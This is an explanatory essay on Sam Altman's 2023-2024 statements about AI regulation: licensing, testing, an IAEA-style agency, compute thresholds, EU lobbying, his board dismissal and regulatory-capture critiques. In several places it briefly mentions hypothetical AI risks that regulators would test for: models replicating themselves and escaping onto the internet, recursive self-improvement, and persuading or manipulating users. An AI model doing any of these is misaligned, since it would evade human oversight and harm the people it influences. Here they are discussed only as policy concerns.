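# Sam Altman on AI regulation and industry self-policing: his 2024 interviews, their reception and what followed

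## Who Sam Altman is, and what he asked of governments before 2024

Sam Altman is an American entrepreneur and investor who has led OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, since 2019. In 2024 he gave several interviews about who should regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI), whether the companies that build it can police themselves, and how countries should coordinate. He had already said much of this in 2023. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and within months Altman was testifying to the US Senate and touring world capitals to argue that AI needed rules.

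Altman was born in 1985, left Stanford University without a degree, and headed Y Combinator, a firm that funds young startups, from 2014 to 2019. He and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. Its stated purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone. AGI loosely means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Training large models is expensive, so OpenAI later added a for-profit subsidiary and capped what investors and employees could earn from it. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) said that the nonprofit fully controlled the subsidiary, that the nonprofit's directors owed their duty to the mission and not to investors, and that most of them were independent and held no equity. Microsoft had invested billions but had no seat on the board. A simple majority of the board could dismiss Altman.

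### The main ways of governing AI

The available tools differ mostly in who decides and in what happens to a company that ignores the decision. Suppose a company is planning a model called Heron that it expects to be a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time.

Under licensing, the company must get a government permit before it builds or releases Heron. An agency can refuse the permit, attach conditions, or take it away later. Under registration, which is much weaker, the company tells the government that Heron exists, and perhaps what it can do, but doesn't need permission.

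Pre-release testing means checking Heron for dangerous abilities before the public can use it. Testers might see whether it can guide a novice through making a pathogen, or copy itself onto outside computers. A legal testing requirement does little unless someone sets the pass mark in advance and a model that fails stays off the market. In an audit, outside experts examine the company's tests and records and report whether Heron meets the standard. Auditors need a standard to check against, so audits usually supplement another rule.

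In a voluntary commitment, the company publicly promises to do some of this. If it then releases Heron untested, it may be embarrassed, but it faces no legal penalty for breaking the promise. Self-policing is the broader practice of companies setting, applying and enforcing their own safety rules, alone or together. Many write these rules down in a safety framework, which lists the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find one. Self-policing is difficult because the person who wants to hold Heron back works for the person who wants to ship it. Its success therefore depends heavily on whether anyone inside the company, such as the board, can overrule the chief executive.

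### The Senate hearing of 16 May 2023

Altman asked for most of these tools at once. In early May 2023 he told Edward Felsenthal, in *Read TIME’s Interview With OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, that companies should have to report models above a certain power to the government, submit them to outside audits and ensure they pass safety evaluations. He also said people should be "skeptical of any company calling for its own regulation", but added that his proposals would burden firms like his most.

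On 16 May he made the case under oath to the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, alongside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Altman called government intervention "critical" and suggested a combination of "licensing and testing requirements" for models above some threshold of capability. His written testimony has "licensing or registration" at the same point. The difference matters because a registration law would have left OpenAI free to release whatever it liked.

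He was firmer when Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three concrete reforms. Altman first proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. Second, he wanted safety standards focused on dangerous abilities, with specific tests that a model must pass before deployment. He gave the example of testing whether a model can replicate itself and escape "into the wild". Third, he would require audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency, who could say whether a model met the standards.

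All of this depends on where the threshold lies, and Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, pressed Altman to say where it should be. Altman said the easiest way would be to set it by the amount of computation that goes into a model, now usually called a compute threshold. Regulators would have to keep adjusting it, and would lower it as researchers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, which he thought would be more accurate but harder to write. Pressed for examples, he offered models that could help create novel biological agents and models that could "persuade, manipulate, influence" a person's behavior or beliefs.

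That last example fits poorly with Altman's answer to Senator Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat. She doubted that anyone could license so vast a technology, and he replied that licensing was meant for systems approaching AGI, not current models. Yet he had already told the hearing that the power of these models to manipulate and persuade was among his greatest concerns, with an election a year away, and Marcus had cited research in which opinionated language models shifted their users' views. Read literally, the persuasion test might have covered GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Altman was improvising and had asked to follow up in writing, so it would be unfair to treat the example as a considered position, but it does show how much of the proposal was still unspecified.

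He was more consistent about whom the rules should spare. He told Senator Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and should not crush startups, open-source projects or independent researchers. He also worried that rules might slow American companies enough for China to get ahead.

IBM's Montgomery disagreed with the basic design and saw no need for an agency to regulate the technology itself. She wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. European lawmakers were taking a similar approach, which would soon cause trouble for Altman.

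The senators were friendly, but several had doubts. Richard Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, called the occasion historic and said he could not recall large companies coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". He questioned whether Congress could respond with enough speed or expertise, and he pointed out that a US agency would have no authority over models built abroad. Altman answered that the United States could lead on international standards, partly through its power over the supply of advanced chips.

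Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, thought the witnesses' willingness to accept rules was genuine. But he had spent most of his career in law enforcement, and he warned that Congress could create ten agencies and "you guys will run circles around them" if they lacked money and scientific expertise. Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, went further and said that the industries that agencies oversee usually end up controlling them. He proposed instead a federal right for anyone harmed by generative AI to sue the company responsible. Altman seemed to think that people could already sue, but agreed that clearer laws would be good. Marcus objected that lawsuits can take a decade.

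Kennedy had opened by asking the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI and might damage it by regulating too eagerly. After hearing Altman's plan, he asked whether Altman, whose own company would be regulated, would be qualified to administer it. "I love my current job," Altman replied, and offered to send recommendations of people who could. The exchange got a laugh.

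Fortune (2023) saw no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping AI rules, and no licensing law followed that year.

### Superintelligence, and the European tour

Six days after the hearing, Altman published a more ambitious plan with two OpenAI co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) concerns AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI". The three thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would surpass experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations.

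They wanted the leading developers to coordinate, either through a joint project that major governments would set up and existing efforts would join, or by agreeing to limit how fast frontier capabilities grow each year. They also expected the world to need an international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. For any effort above a threshold of capability or computing resources, the agency could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict deployment. It could track computing power and energy use to find out who was building what. It would deal only with existential risk and leave questions such as what an AI may say to individual countries. They wrote that somebody still had to work out how to make a superintelligence safe, which they called an open research question.

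This plan would start with self-policing. Companies would voluntarily adopt parts of what the agency might one day require, and individual countries could then put the rules into law. The plan gave no figure for the threshold or the yearly limit, and did not explain how to measure growth in capability. It was much more definite that models below the threshold should escape "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits", and it treated the risks of existing systems as comparable to those of other internet technologies.

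The European Union was then finishing a law that would cover existing systems. The AI Act sorts AI by the risk of its use and puts heavy duties on "high-risk" uses. A general-purpose model fits this scheme awkwardly, because the same model can write a joke or screen job applicants. On 24 May, Altman called the current draft "over-regulating", Mukherjee and Coulter reported for Reuters in *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI says has no plans to leave Europe*. He said in London that OpenAI would try to comply, but "if we can't comply we will cease operating", a remark Chan (2023) quoted from the *Financial Times*.

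European politicians took this as a threat. Thierry Breton, the European commissioner in charge of digital policy, accused the company of blackmail, and The Decoder (2023), a technology news site, reported a similar reply from Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the European Parliament who had worked on the law. By 26 May Altman had backed down, tweeting that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and "of course" had "no plans to leave". The German broadcaster DW (2023) called this a U-turn, while The Decoder wrote that his original remark had merely stated the obvious. The remark was conditional, and any company might say the same of any law. But he had told Reuters he had heard the draft was "going to get pulled back", so he was plainly hoping for a weaker text.

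On 20 June, Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, reported in TIME that OpenAI had privately pressed European officials to soften the EU's AI Act while publicly calling for stronger guardrails. Perrigo drew on documents that TIME had obtained through freedom-of-information requests, and reported that OpenAI wanted to keep its tools out of the "high-risk" class. Amendments that OpenAI proposed appeared in the version that the European Parliament approved on 14 June, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI’s lobbying efforts*. That version still had to go through negotiations before becoming law.

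OpenAI has a partial defence against the charge of hypocrisy. Altman had been saying for weeks that strict rules should apply to future models and not to GPT-4, and lobbying to spare existing products is consistent with that. But the licensing agency and the international inspectorate were only ideas, while the AI Act was a bill close to passing. At the Senate hearing, Blumenthal had described industries that come to Congress "all in favor of rules, but not those rules". He had thought OpenAI was different, but in Brussels, at least, the company fitted his description fairly well.

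### Promises in July, a dismissal in November

The first concrete result in the United States was a set of voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which the White House announced on 21 July 2023. The seven companies promised to have their own staff and outside experts test models before release for dangers including help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. They would share information about risks with governments and one another, protect their models' weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft, and let outsiders report flaws. They also promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images, publish accounts of what their models could and could not do, research harms such as bias, and use AI on problems like disease and climate change.

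Under the commitments, the maker of Heron would have it tested by outsiders, but the company would choose the testers and decide what to do if the tests went badly. There would be no fixed pass mark. The commitments about particular models covered only those more powerful than any then on the market, so GPT-4 was exempt. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on the same subjects came into force. Whether they kept them was disputed in 2024.

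By autumn Altman sounded less urgent about that regulation. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in San Francisco in mid-November, he said that "We don't need heavy regulation here or probably for the next couple generations" of models. Bloomberg's *Altman Says ‘Heavy Regulation’ on AI Not Needed Yet, But Will Be* (2023) quotes him as adding that once a model could match the output of a whole company, country or world, "maybe we do want some collective supervision". This was not a reversal, since he had also excused existing models in May, but the threshold had changed. In May he had said licensing should begin when a model could help someone build a biological weapon, which might happen long before one could do the work of a whole company. He had also called regulation "critical" then, and now said only "maybe". He did not define "heavy", so his remarks could be compatible with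 lighter measures such as mandatory testing.

Days later, on 17 November, OpenAI's board dismissed him as chief executive. It said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" but gave no public details. Legally, the structure Altman had described to the Senate worked as designed. Four directors, including Sutskever, outvoted Altman and Brockman, the board's chairman, and did not need any investor's consent.

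After the dismissal, Microsoft, which had no seat or vote on the board, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him. Investors pushed for his return, and 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned. Many of them had money at stake because a planned share sale valuing the company at about $86 billion was in doubt. Sutskever also signed the letter and apologized for his part in the dismissal. Altman was chief executive again five days after the board removed him. Of the four directors who had voted him out, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

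The old board won some concessions. Altman came back without a seat on the board and agreed to an investigation by outside lawyers. In March 2024 the investigation concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board. OpenAI released no written report. Two months later Helen Toner, a director who had lost her seat, said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. If she is right, the directors were having trouble supervising him long before they tried to fire him.

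## January to March 2024: an international agency, and who should write the rules

Bill Gates released the first Altman interview of 2024, a podcast conversation, on 11 January, but the two had recorded it before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, according to Axios' *Even Bill Gates was surprised by ChatGPT* (2024). When Gates pressed him on what regulation he wanted, Altman said "we're starting to figure that out" and suggested rules for only a handful of the world's most powerful systems. He expected the technology to move quickly towards systems with 100,000 or even a million times the computing power of GPT-4. For those he again proposed an agency like the IAEA, with inspections. He had doubted that countries would accept one until his 2023 tour, when he found "almost universal support" among the heads of state he asked, none of whom he named.

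Gates was less hopeful. He replied that to stop the entire world from doing something dangerous, "you'd almost want global government", and that countries already struggled to cooperate on climate and terrorism, according to the longer extracts in Fox Business' *Bill Gates floats 'global government' during discussion of AI regulation*. Altman conceded that an agency would help only with "the biggest tier of risks" and that much smaller systems would still go wrong, "in some cases, probably pretty badly wrong".

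A week later, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, he said that the tech industry had a responsibility to get society's input on an AI system's values and safety thresholds, according to the Forum's paraphrase (World Economic Forum, 2024). This is a modest form of public control, since a company that asks for input can still ignore it.

### The Dubai interview

On 13 February Altman appeared by video at the World Governments Summit in Dubai. Omar Al Olama, the minister for AI in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), interviewed him and asked what single regulatory decision he would make if they swapped jobs for a day. The fullest record of Altman's answer is a machine-generated transcript of the broadcast, ET Now's *Societal Misalignments Worse Than Killer Robots?* (2024).

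Altman first said he would create "more of a regulatory sandbox". In such a sandbox, a regulator lets companies try new products on a limited scale and under supervision, often with some rules relaxed, and uses the results to decide the permanent rules. Altman thought it very hard to get the rules right "in a vacuum", and preferred to let people experiment with AI in a contained setting, see what went wrong, and then write the regulation.

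Al Olama told him that the UAE already had such a programme, called RegLab. Altman then asked to change his answer. He said that if he had only one day in office, he would host a conference of world leaders about a global system for the most powerful AI, modelled on the IAEA. They would discuss what audits and safety measures should be in place before anyone could deploy a superintelligence. He had given two quite different answers in a couple of minutes, since a sandbox lets regulators learn from deployment, while his agency would set conditions that a developer must meet before deploying. The two can coexist if the sandbox is for ordinary systems and the agency is for extreme ones, but he didn't say where the line between them would be.

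Bloomberg's account went further than Altman's words. *Sam Altman says the UAE could become a 'regulatory sandbox' for AI* (Newman, 2024) reported him saying that the country could serve as the world's sandbox and later spearhead global rules. In the transcript, Altman says he would set up the sandbox if he were the UAE's minister, and says only that the country would be well placed to lead the discussions about a global system. A separate press transcription in *OpenAI's Altman reveals deepest AI fears, hopes to UAE audience* (van Zyl, 2024) has him saying much the same.

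Altman had business reasons to flatter his hosts. As Newman noted, he was seeking Middle Eastern investors for a semiconductor venture, and OpenAI had a partnership with G42, an Emirati AI company that the country's national security adviser controls. Gambrell (2024), in *OpenAI CEO warns that 'societal misalignments' could make artificial intelligence dangerous*, an Associated Press report, pointed out that the UAE is an autocracy that tightly controls speech, and that G42 had faced allegations of spying. The interview did not cover these issues or Altman's business interests in the region.

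Gambrell also wrote that Altman had stressed that AI companies shouldn't be "in the driver's seat" in regulating their industry. The phrase is Gambrell's. In the transcript, Altman says the world must move from debate to an action plan within a few years. When Al Olama asks what exactly that would take, Altman replies, "I honestly don't think that is for OpenAI to say." He adds that OpenAI had contributed ideas, but that world leaders would have to come together and the plan was "not for us to set". Gambrell's paraphrase is fair, although Altman was talking about a global plan and not about regulation in general. Deferring to world leaders also meant that Altman didn't have to give details, though nine months earlier he had offered Senator Kennedy a three-part plan that began with a licensing agency.

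Al Olama also asked Altman what kept him up at night. Altman said he was less interested in killer robots than in "very subtle societal misalignments", in which AI systems are out in society and "through no particular ill intention, things just go horribly wrong". AI researchers usually call a system misaligned when it pursues goals its makers didn't intend. Altman seemed to mean something broader, perhaps a poor fit between the technology and the society using it, but he gave no example.

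Nagpaul (2024), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says 'very subtle societal misalignments' with AI*, connected this worry to a lack of international regulation. Altman did not, and it is hard to see how his agency would help. It would inspect only a few extremely powerful systems, so it would not cover a popular chatbot that stayed below the threshold but slowly did harm.

### Harvard, and the threshold

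Altman said a little more about the threshold at Harvard on 1 May. HKS Student Policy Review's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* quotes him imagining that about ten systems in the world would be above it. Whoever had one would have to accept the equivalent of weapons inspectors (the student journal printed "weapons and specters", almost certainly a mishearing), and international policy would focus on "catastrophic risk that affects all of us". He seems to have meant a threshold of capability, as in his Senate testimony, but he did not say how to measure it.

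Altman said the plan was workable "if the technology goes like we think it's going to go". If someone could make AGI on a laptop, which he doubted but couldn't rule out, he said "you need a super different policy approach".

On the same visit, Altman told reporters that in another time government would have been developing AI, and that because industry was doing it instead, the two needed a "shared understanding". He thought their expectations for the next few years of progress were still too far apart. Harvard Magazine (2024) also reports his view that controls should apply to the results of research, because nobody can tell in advance which discovery will matter. His examples were "deciding to deploy GPT-5 or not, deciding where the threshold should be". He said OpenAI put "extreme care" into those decisions. His international agency would take over much the same decisions.

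### How the IAEA works

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires every member state without nuclear weapons to sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Safeguards are the agency's checks that nobody is diverting nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) explains how they work.

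The state first declares all its nuclear material and every facility that stores, processes or uses it. It fills in a design questionnaire for each facility, and inspectors visit to check whether the building matches the answers.

Then comes accounting. The agency and the state divide each facility into areas, and the operator measures whatever enters or leaves each one. At the end of a period the operator takes a physical inventory, and the agency calculates:

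material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a storage site starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 100 kg and ships 80 kg. It should now hold 520 kg. If an inventory shows 519 kg, 1 kg is unaccounted for. Measurement error may explain a small gap, but inspectors have to investigate a large one. Even with nuclear material, accounting alone could miss a bomb's worth of plutonium in a year at some reprocessing plants, because they handle so much of it.

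Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor sites between visits. A broken seal is a sign that somebody may have opened a container, and a camera above a reactor records whether anyone has removed the cover to reach the fuel. Inspectors also take samples for laboratory analysis. Georgia Tech describes them counting spent fuel rods in cooling ponds and walking miles of corridor with heavy equipment.

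The agency carries out three kinds of inspection. Ad hoc inspections check a state's first declaration, or material about to cross a border. Routine inspections cover agreed points in declared facilities. If the agency thinks its information is inadequate, it can ask for a special inspection, which may include places the state never declared.

How often IAEA inspectors visit depends on the "significant quantity", which the agency defines as the approximate amount of a material from which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded" (quoted in Moore 2025, *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*). The agency aims to detect the loss of one such quantity before a state could turn it into material fit for a weapon.

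| Material | Significant quantity | Time allowed for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month if separated, 3 months in spent fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month if separated, 3 months in spent fuel |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg | 1 month if separated, 3 months in spent fuel |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 1 year |
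| Depleted uranium | 20 tonnes | 1 year |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 1 year |

Money and politics, as well as physics, help to keep these figures where they are. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. Moore calculates that if the IAEA also used 4 kg, it would have to inspect about twice as often, which it can't easily afford.

When the agency finds a violation, its director general reports to the Board of Governors, a body of member states. The agency doesn't have to prove that anyone was building a bomb, because diversion "for purposes unknown" is enough. It can't punish a state by itself, but the board can call on the state to remedy the violation and refer the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorize force.

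In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field verification activities at over 1,300 sites. Its best-known failure was in Iraq, where inspectors checked the declared sites and missed a secret weapons programme that came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War. Carlson and colleagues explain that the agency then had no procedures for finding a programme with no obvious links to declared facilities. It responded with an additional protocol that gives inspectors more information and wider access, and by 2020 the protocol was in force in 136 states.

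Inspectors' access still depends on the state. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993. The IAEA stopped its verification work in Iran when Israel began attacking nuclear sites there in June 2025 (IAEA, 2025). By November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, but the director general told the board that the status of Iran's enriched uranium still needed to be addressed urgently.

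The treaty also treats its five recognized nuclear powers differently. Each chooses which of its facilities to offer for inspection and can later withdraw them. The United States and China, home to the leading AI developers, are both among the five, and both can veto action by the Security Council. An AI agency built the same way would have the least power over the countries it most needed to inspect, which is a problem for Altman's analogy.

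### Counting chips and copying weights

Computing power is the closest thing AI has to uranium. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make, in data centers that use a lot of electricity. An agency could count the chips as they left the factory, register the data centers and ask operators to declare large training runs. OpenAI's 2023 plan for superintelligence included the same idea.

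But an inspector learns much less from finding a chip than from finding a kilogram of plutonium. The same data center can train a dangerous model, forecast the weather or recommend videos. The inspector needs to know what the chips have been computing, and companies will want to keep that secret.

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a way to find out. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were training, and the developer would keep a detailed record of each training run. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and test whether the snapshots matched the declared run. They would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile unregistered chips. The scheme resembles material accounting, but it would need new security features in the hardware and the cooperation of the countries that make the chips.

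A finished model is a harder problem because its weights are a file that can be copied. Somebody could copy the weights of Heron, the imaginary frontier model, onto a few drives and carry them out of the building. Running the copy would take far fewer chips than training the model did. Inspectors could insist on good security around the weights, but they couldn't discover a theft by taking inventory, because the original would still be there. Security wouldn't help if the developer had already published the weights for anyone to download.

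As Altman had told the Senate, regulators would also have to keep lowering a compute threshold as algorithms improved, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little from year to year. Each reduction would give the agency more developers to inspect, and the laptop case he raised at Harvard is the extreme result of that process.

These objections suggest that an AI agency would be much better at overseeing the creation of powerful models than at controlling their spread. It might still be valuable. If only about ten systems in the world were above the threshold, early notice of the eleventh would give governments time to act, and the IAEA has been useful for decades despite gaps in its oversight. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, compared the two cases and was fairly optimistic. He concluded that if governments prepared early,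 they could reduce the foreseeable problems of verification to a level that nuclear arms control had managed. They would need ways to check hardware without exposing secrets, and at least a partial inspection system already running by the time the political will existed.

Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed a body that would certify countries instead of inspecting companies, much as international organizations check national oversight of aviation and shipping. Each country would regulate its own developers. Members would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also deny those countries advanced chips. The threat of lost trade would help enforce the rules, which the IAEA leaves to the Security Council. That threat would be weaker against a country whose AI products and chips everyone else wanted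 to buy.

The bigger obstacle has been political. AFP's *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation* (2026) reports that Altman was still asking for "something like the IAEA" in New Delhi in February 2026. At the same summit, the head of the US delegation, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, ruled it out, saying "We totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). Brookings, a Washington research institute, saw some remaining openness to voluntary, non-binding cooperation, but that leaves little room for an agency with the power to inspect. Whatever heads of state told Altman in 2023, the US, home to the most important AI companies, no longer supported the idea, if it ever had.

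### "No company should be making these decisions"

In March 2024, on Lex Fridman's podcast, Altman used his own firing to argue for government rules. Fridman said that whoever built AGI first would have a lot of power, and asked whether Altman trusted himself with it.

According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, Altman said that neither he nor anyone else should have total control over OpenAI or AGI. He admitted that although the board had the legal power to fire him, "in practice, it didn't quite work", and he called this "its own kind of governance failure". He still didn't want special voting control over the company. "I continue to think that no company should be making these decisions", he said, adding that governments needed to "put rules of the road in place".

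This is a better argument than the one he made in Dubai, where he said only that a global plan wasn't OpenAI's to set. He now gave a reason for outsiders to be wary of leaving matters to OpenAI. The safeguard he had described to the Senate in 2023, a board that could remove him, had failed when the directors used it. If a company's internal checks can fail like this, someone outside the company must have the power to stop it.

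Altman told Fridman that most corporate boards answer to shareholders, but nonprofit boards don't "really answer to anyone but themselves". He wanted OpenAI's board to answer "to the world as a whole", as far as that was practical. He also thought the old board had too little experience and had shrunk from nine members to six because they couldn't agree on whom to add. In Davos he had said that the board was "sort of just neglected" during a wild year (Chan and Keaten, 2024, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's board was 'sort of just neglected'*).

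These explanations are reasonable, but they understate Altman's own part in the failure, because he fought the decision. He acknowledged this and said he could explain why it was all right. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, wasn't convinced. Altman had told Fridman that at times he thought the crisis might be among the worst things ever to happen for AI safety. Mowshowitz asked why, in that case, Altman hadn't supported an orderly change of leadership, and took the remark as a confession that he had been willing to put safety at risk to keep power. Altman would presumably answer that the company was falling apart without him and that he came back to hold it together. Both accounts fit the public facts, and in both the board couldn't enforce its decision.

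The interview also casts some doubt on what the rules would be for. Asked about losing control of an AGI, Altman said it wasn't his top worry. He called the idea of an AI escaping onto the internet a "theatrical risk" and thought some safety researchers had become fixated on it at the expense of other dangers, although he was glad they worked on it. Mowshowitz called this description "strategically hostile". It is odd, given that Altman's own example in his Senate testimony of what a licensing agency should test for was a model that could replicate itself and escape.

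### The capture argument

Right after calling for rules of the road, Altman told Fridman that "people like Marc Andreessen or whatever" would say he was aiming for regulatory capture. "I'm just willing to be misunderstood there," he said. "It's not true."

Regulatory capture is regulation shaped to serve the firms it governs, for instance by keeping out smaller rivals. The economist George Stigler made the classic argument in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because they benefit from it. Senator Hawley had raised a version of this concern at the 2023 hearing. The argument has three main parts when applied to AI licensing.

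One is cost. If the tests, audits and lawyers needed for a licence cost $20 million, a company spending $2 billion on Heron would hardly notice, but a startup with $30 million in the bank couldn't compete. Another is expertise. An agency would need people who understand frontier models, and most of them work, or hope to work, for the companies it would regulate. Finally, the first companies to get licences would help define a "safe" model, and they would naturally describe something like their own.

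The hosts of *All-In*, a podcast by four technology investors, made the same charge within days of Altman's proposal at the Senate hearing. In an episode with "Sam Altman plays chess with regulators" in the title, they treated licensing as a clever move for a company already ahead. One host, David Sacks, later became President Trump's adviser on AI.

Andreessen (2023), a venture capitalist, made the case at length the following month in *Why AI Will Save the World*, borrowing a story about Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol. Baptists supported the ban because they sincerely thought drink was evil, and bootleggers because it let them sell illegal drink without lawful competition. He argued that the Baptists in AI are people who truly fear the technology, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from a government-protected cartel. He expected the bootleggers to win, as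 he thought the big banks had after the 2008 financial crisis, when new rules meant to restrain them left them larger than before.

Smaller AI companies had similar fears. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI developer Cohere, told the World Economic Forum's podcast in Davos that "we have to protect the little guy", and that this should be a top priority for regulators. By 2026 the White House was making the argument too. Kratsios said in New Delhi that focusing AI policy on safety and speculative risks "entrenches incumbents".

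The argument is partly persuasive. OpenAI would have had great influence over any licensing agency set up in 2023, because few people outside the leading companies knew how to test a frontier model. But it also has several problems.

Altman's proposals had exempted small companies from the start, and in May 2024 he suggested basing the threshold on the cost of training. A startup building on somebody else's model would need no licence. This answers Gomez's objection better than Andreessen's, since Andreessen can reply that the companies most likely to threaten OpenAI are those about to cross the threshold. But a company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford to test it.

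The story about bootleggers also doesn't show that licensing is a bad idea, even if Altman's motives were entirely selfish. Bootleggers' profits don't prove that alcohol is harmless. A rule can benefit an incumbent and still prevent a disaster, so it has to be judged on its merits. Andreessen's firm invests in AI startups and had its own commercial reasons to oppose licensing, but that doesn't make him wrong either.

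For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about what regulatory capture would look like in the United States and how companies might achieve it. The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favored some goals at the expense of others. The channels of influence they described most often were agenda-setting (15 of the 17 interviews), advocacy (13), the capture of academic research (10) and the management of information (nine).

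The seventeen interviews record the beliefs of informed people, some of whom may have favored regulation to begin with, so they can't establish how often capture happens. Still, the finding fits OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels in 2023. According to Andreessen's theory, an incumbent will welcome burdensome rules because its rivals will suffer more, but when OpenAI faced an actual bill, it asked for a lighter burden on itself.

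## May 2024: safety tests for the most powerful models

In two interviews in one week of May 2024, Altman said more about how a regulator should decide which models to control. On 7 May he took part in a Brookings webinar, where Brookings fellow Valerie Wirtschafter asked whether governments could regulate AI through the computing power that goes into it. She had doubts, because she thought risk and computing power often, but not always, went together.

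Brookings' transcript *Shifting Geopolitics in the Age of AI* (2024) quotes Altman agreeing with "the spirit" of compute thresholds, which he took to be that small startups and open-source developers should escape regulation while the largest models face more of it. But he expected progress to bring surprises, and said one could imagine "much smaller models in the future that can still do quite impactful things". He preferred a "test based framework", with safety tests for "quite powerful models" and "some sort of regime" for any model that the tests suggested was capable of serious harm.

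Altman didn't describe the regime. Under his Senate plan, a model that failed its tests would have stayed off the market, whereas under his May 2024 proposal a bad result would lead to further rules of some kind.

The plan is also slightly circular, because if the tests apply only to powerful models, somebody has to decide which models are powerful before testing them. Good tests can occupy specialists for weeks, so a regulator can't test every model. It needs a quick way to choose, and a developer can calculate how much computing power a model will use in training before training starts. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), recommended using compute as a first filter and tests to determine what a developer must do. Altman's framework probably needs the same combination, although he offered tests as the better alternative to compute.

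He also hoped that powerful models would stay expensive and complex enough for a while that their makers would be "responsible, serious actors". That hope is hard to reconcile with his warning, because if a much smaller model can be dangerous, its maker needn't be rich or well known and may not volunteer for a test.

### The *All-In* interview

On 10 May Altman appeared on *All-In*, the investors' podcast whose hosts had treated his licensing proposal as a clever chess move. According to Swell AI's machine-made *Transcript for In conversation with Sam Altman*, he again asked for an international agency to ensure "reasonable safety testing" of the most powerful systems. He thought frontier models would be able to cause "significant global harm" fairly soon.

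His two examples of what to test for were recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds better versions of itself, and autonomously designing and deploying a biological weapon. A model would need testing if it was technically capable of these things, even if nobody meant to use it that way. He said GPT-4 posed no material threat of either kind.

The list no longer included persuasion, which had been on it in 2023. Three days earlier, at Brookings, he had said that personalized, one-on-one persuasion by AI scared him more than mass disinformation, but he didn't suggest that the agency test for it. He did want the agency to make sure that systems would not "escape", two months after telling Lex Fridman that this was a "theatrical risk".

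One host raised the risk of regulatory capture, saying that OpenAI could afford lobbyists and startups couldn't. Altman replied that he would be "fine with" a rule that covered only models trained on a machine that cost "more than 10 billion or more than 100 billion" dollars. He thought such a threshold would put no burden on startups.

Another host complained about bills that would let the government audit a company's code and weights and approve a model before release. The host said none of it would make sense in 12 months anyway. Altman agreed and said he had pushed for an agency rather than rules written into law because "in 12 months, it will all be written wrong". Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says the AI revolution should face regulations* also quotes this remark. He doubted that even true experts could write rules that would still be right in 12 or 24 months. The host introduced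 the 12-month figure, and neither man gave any evidence for it.

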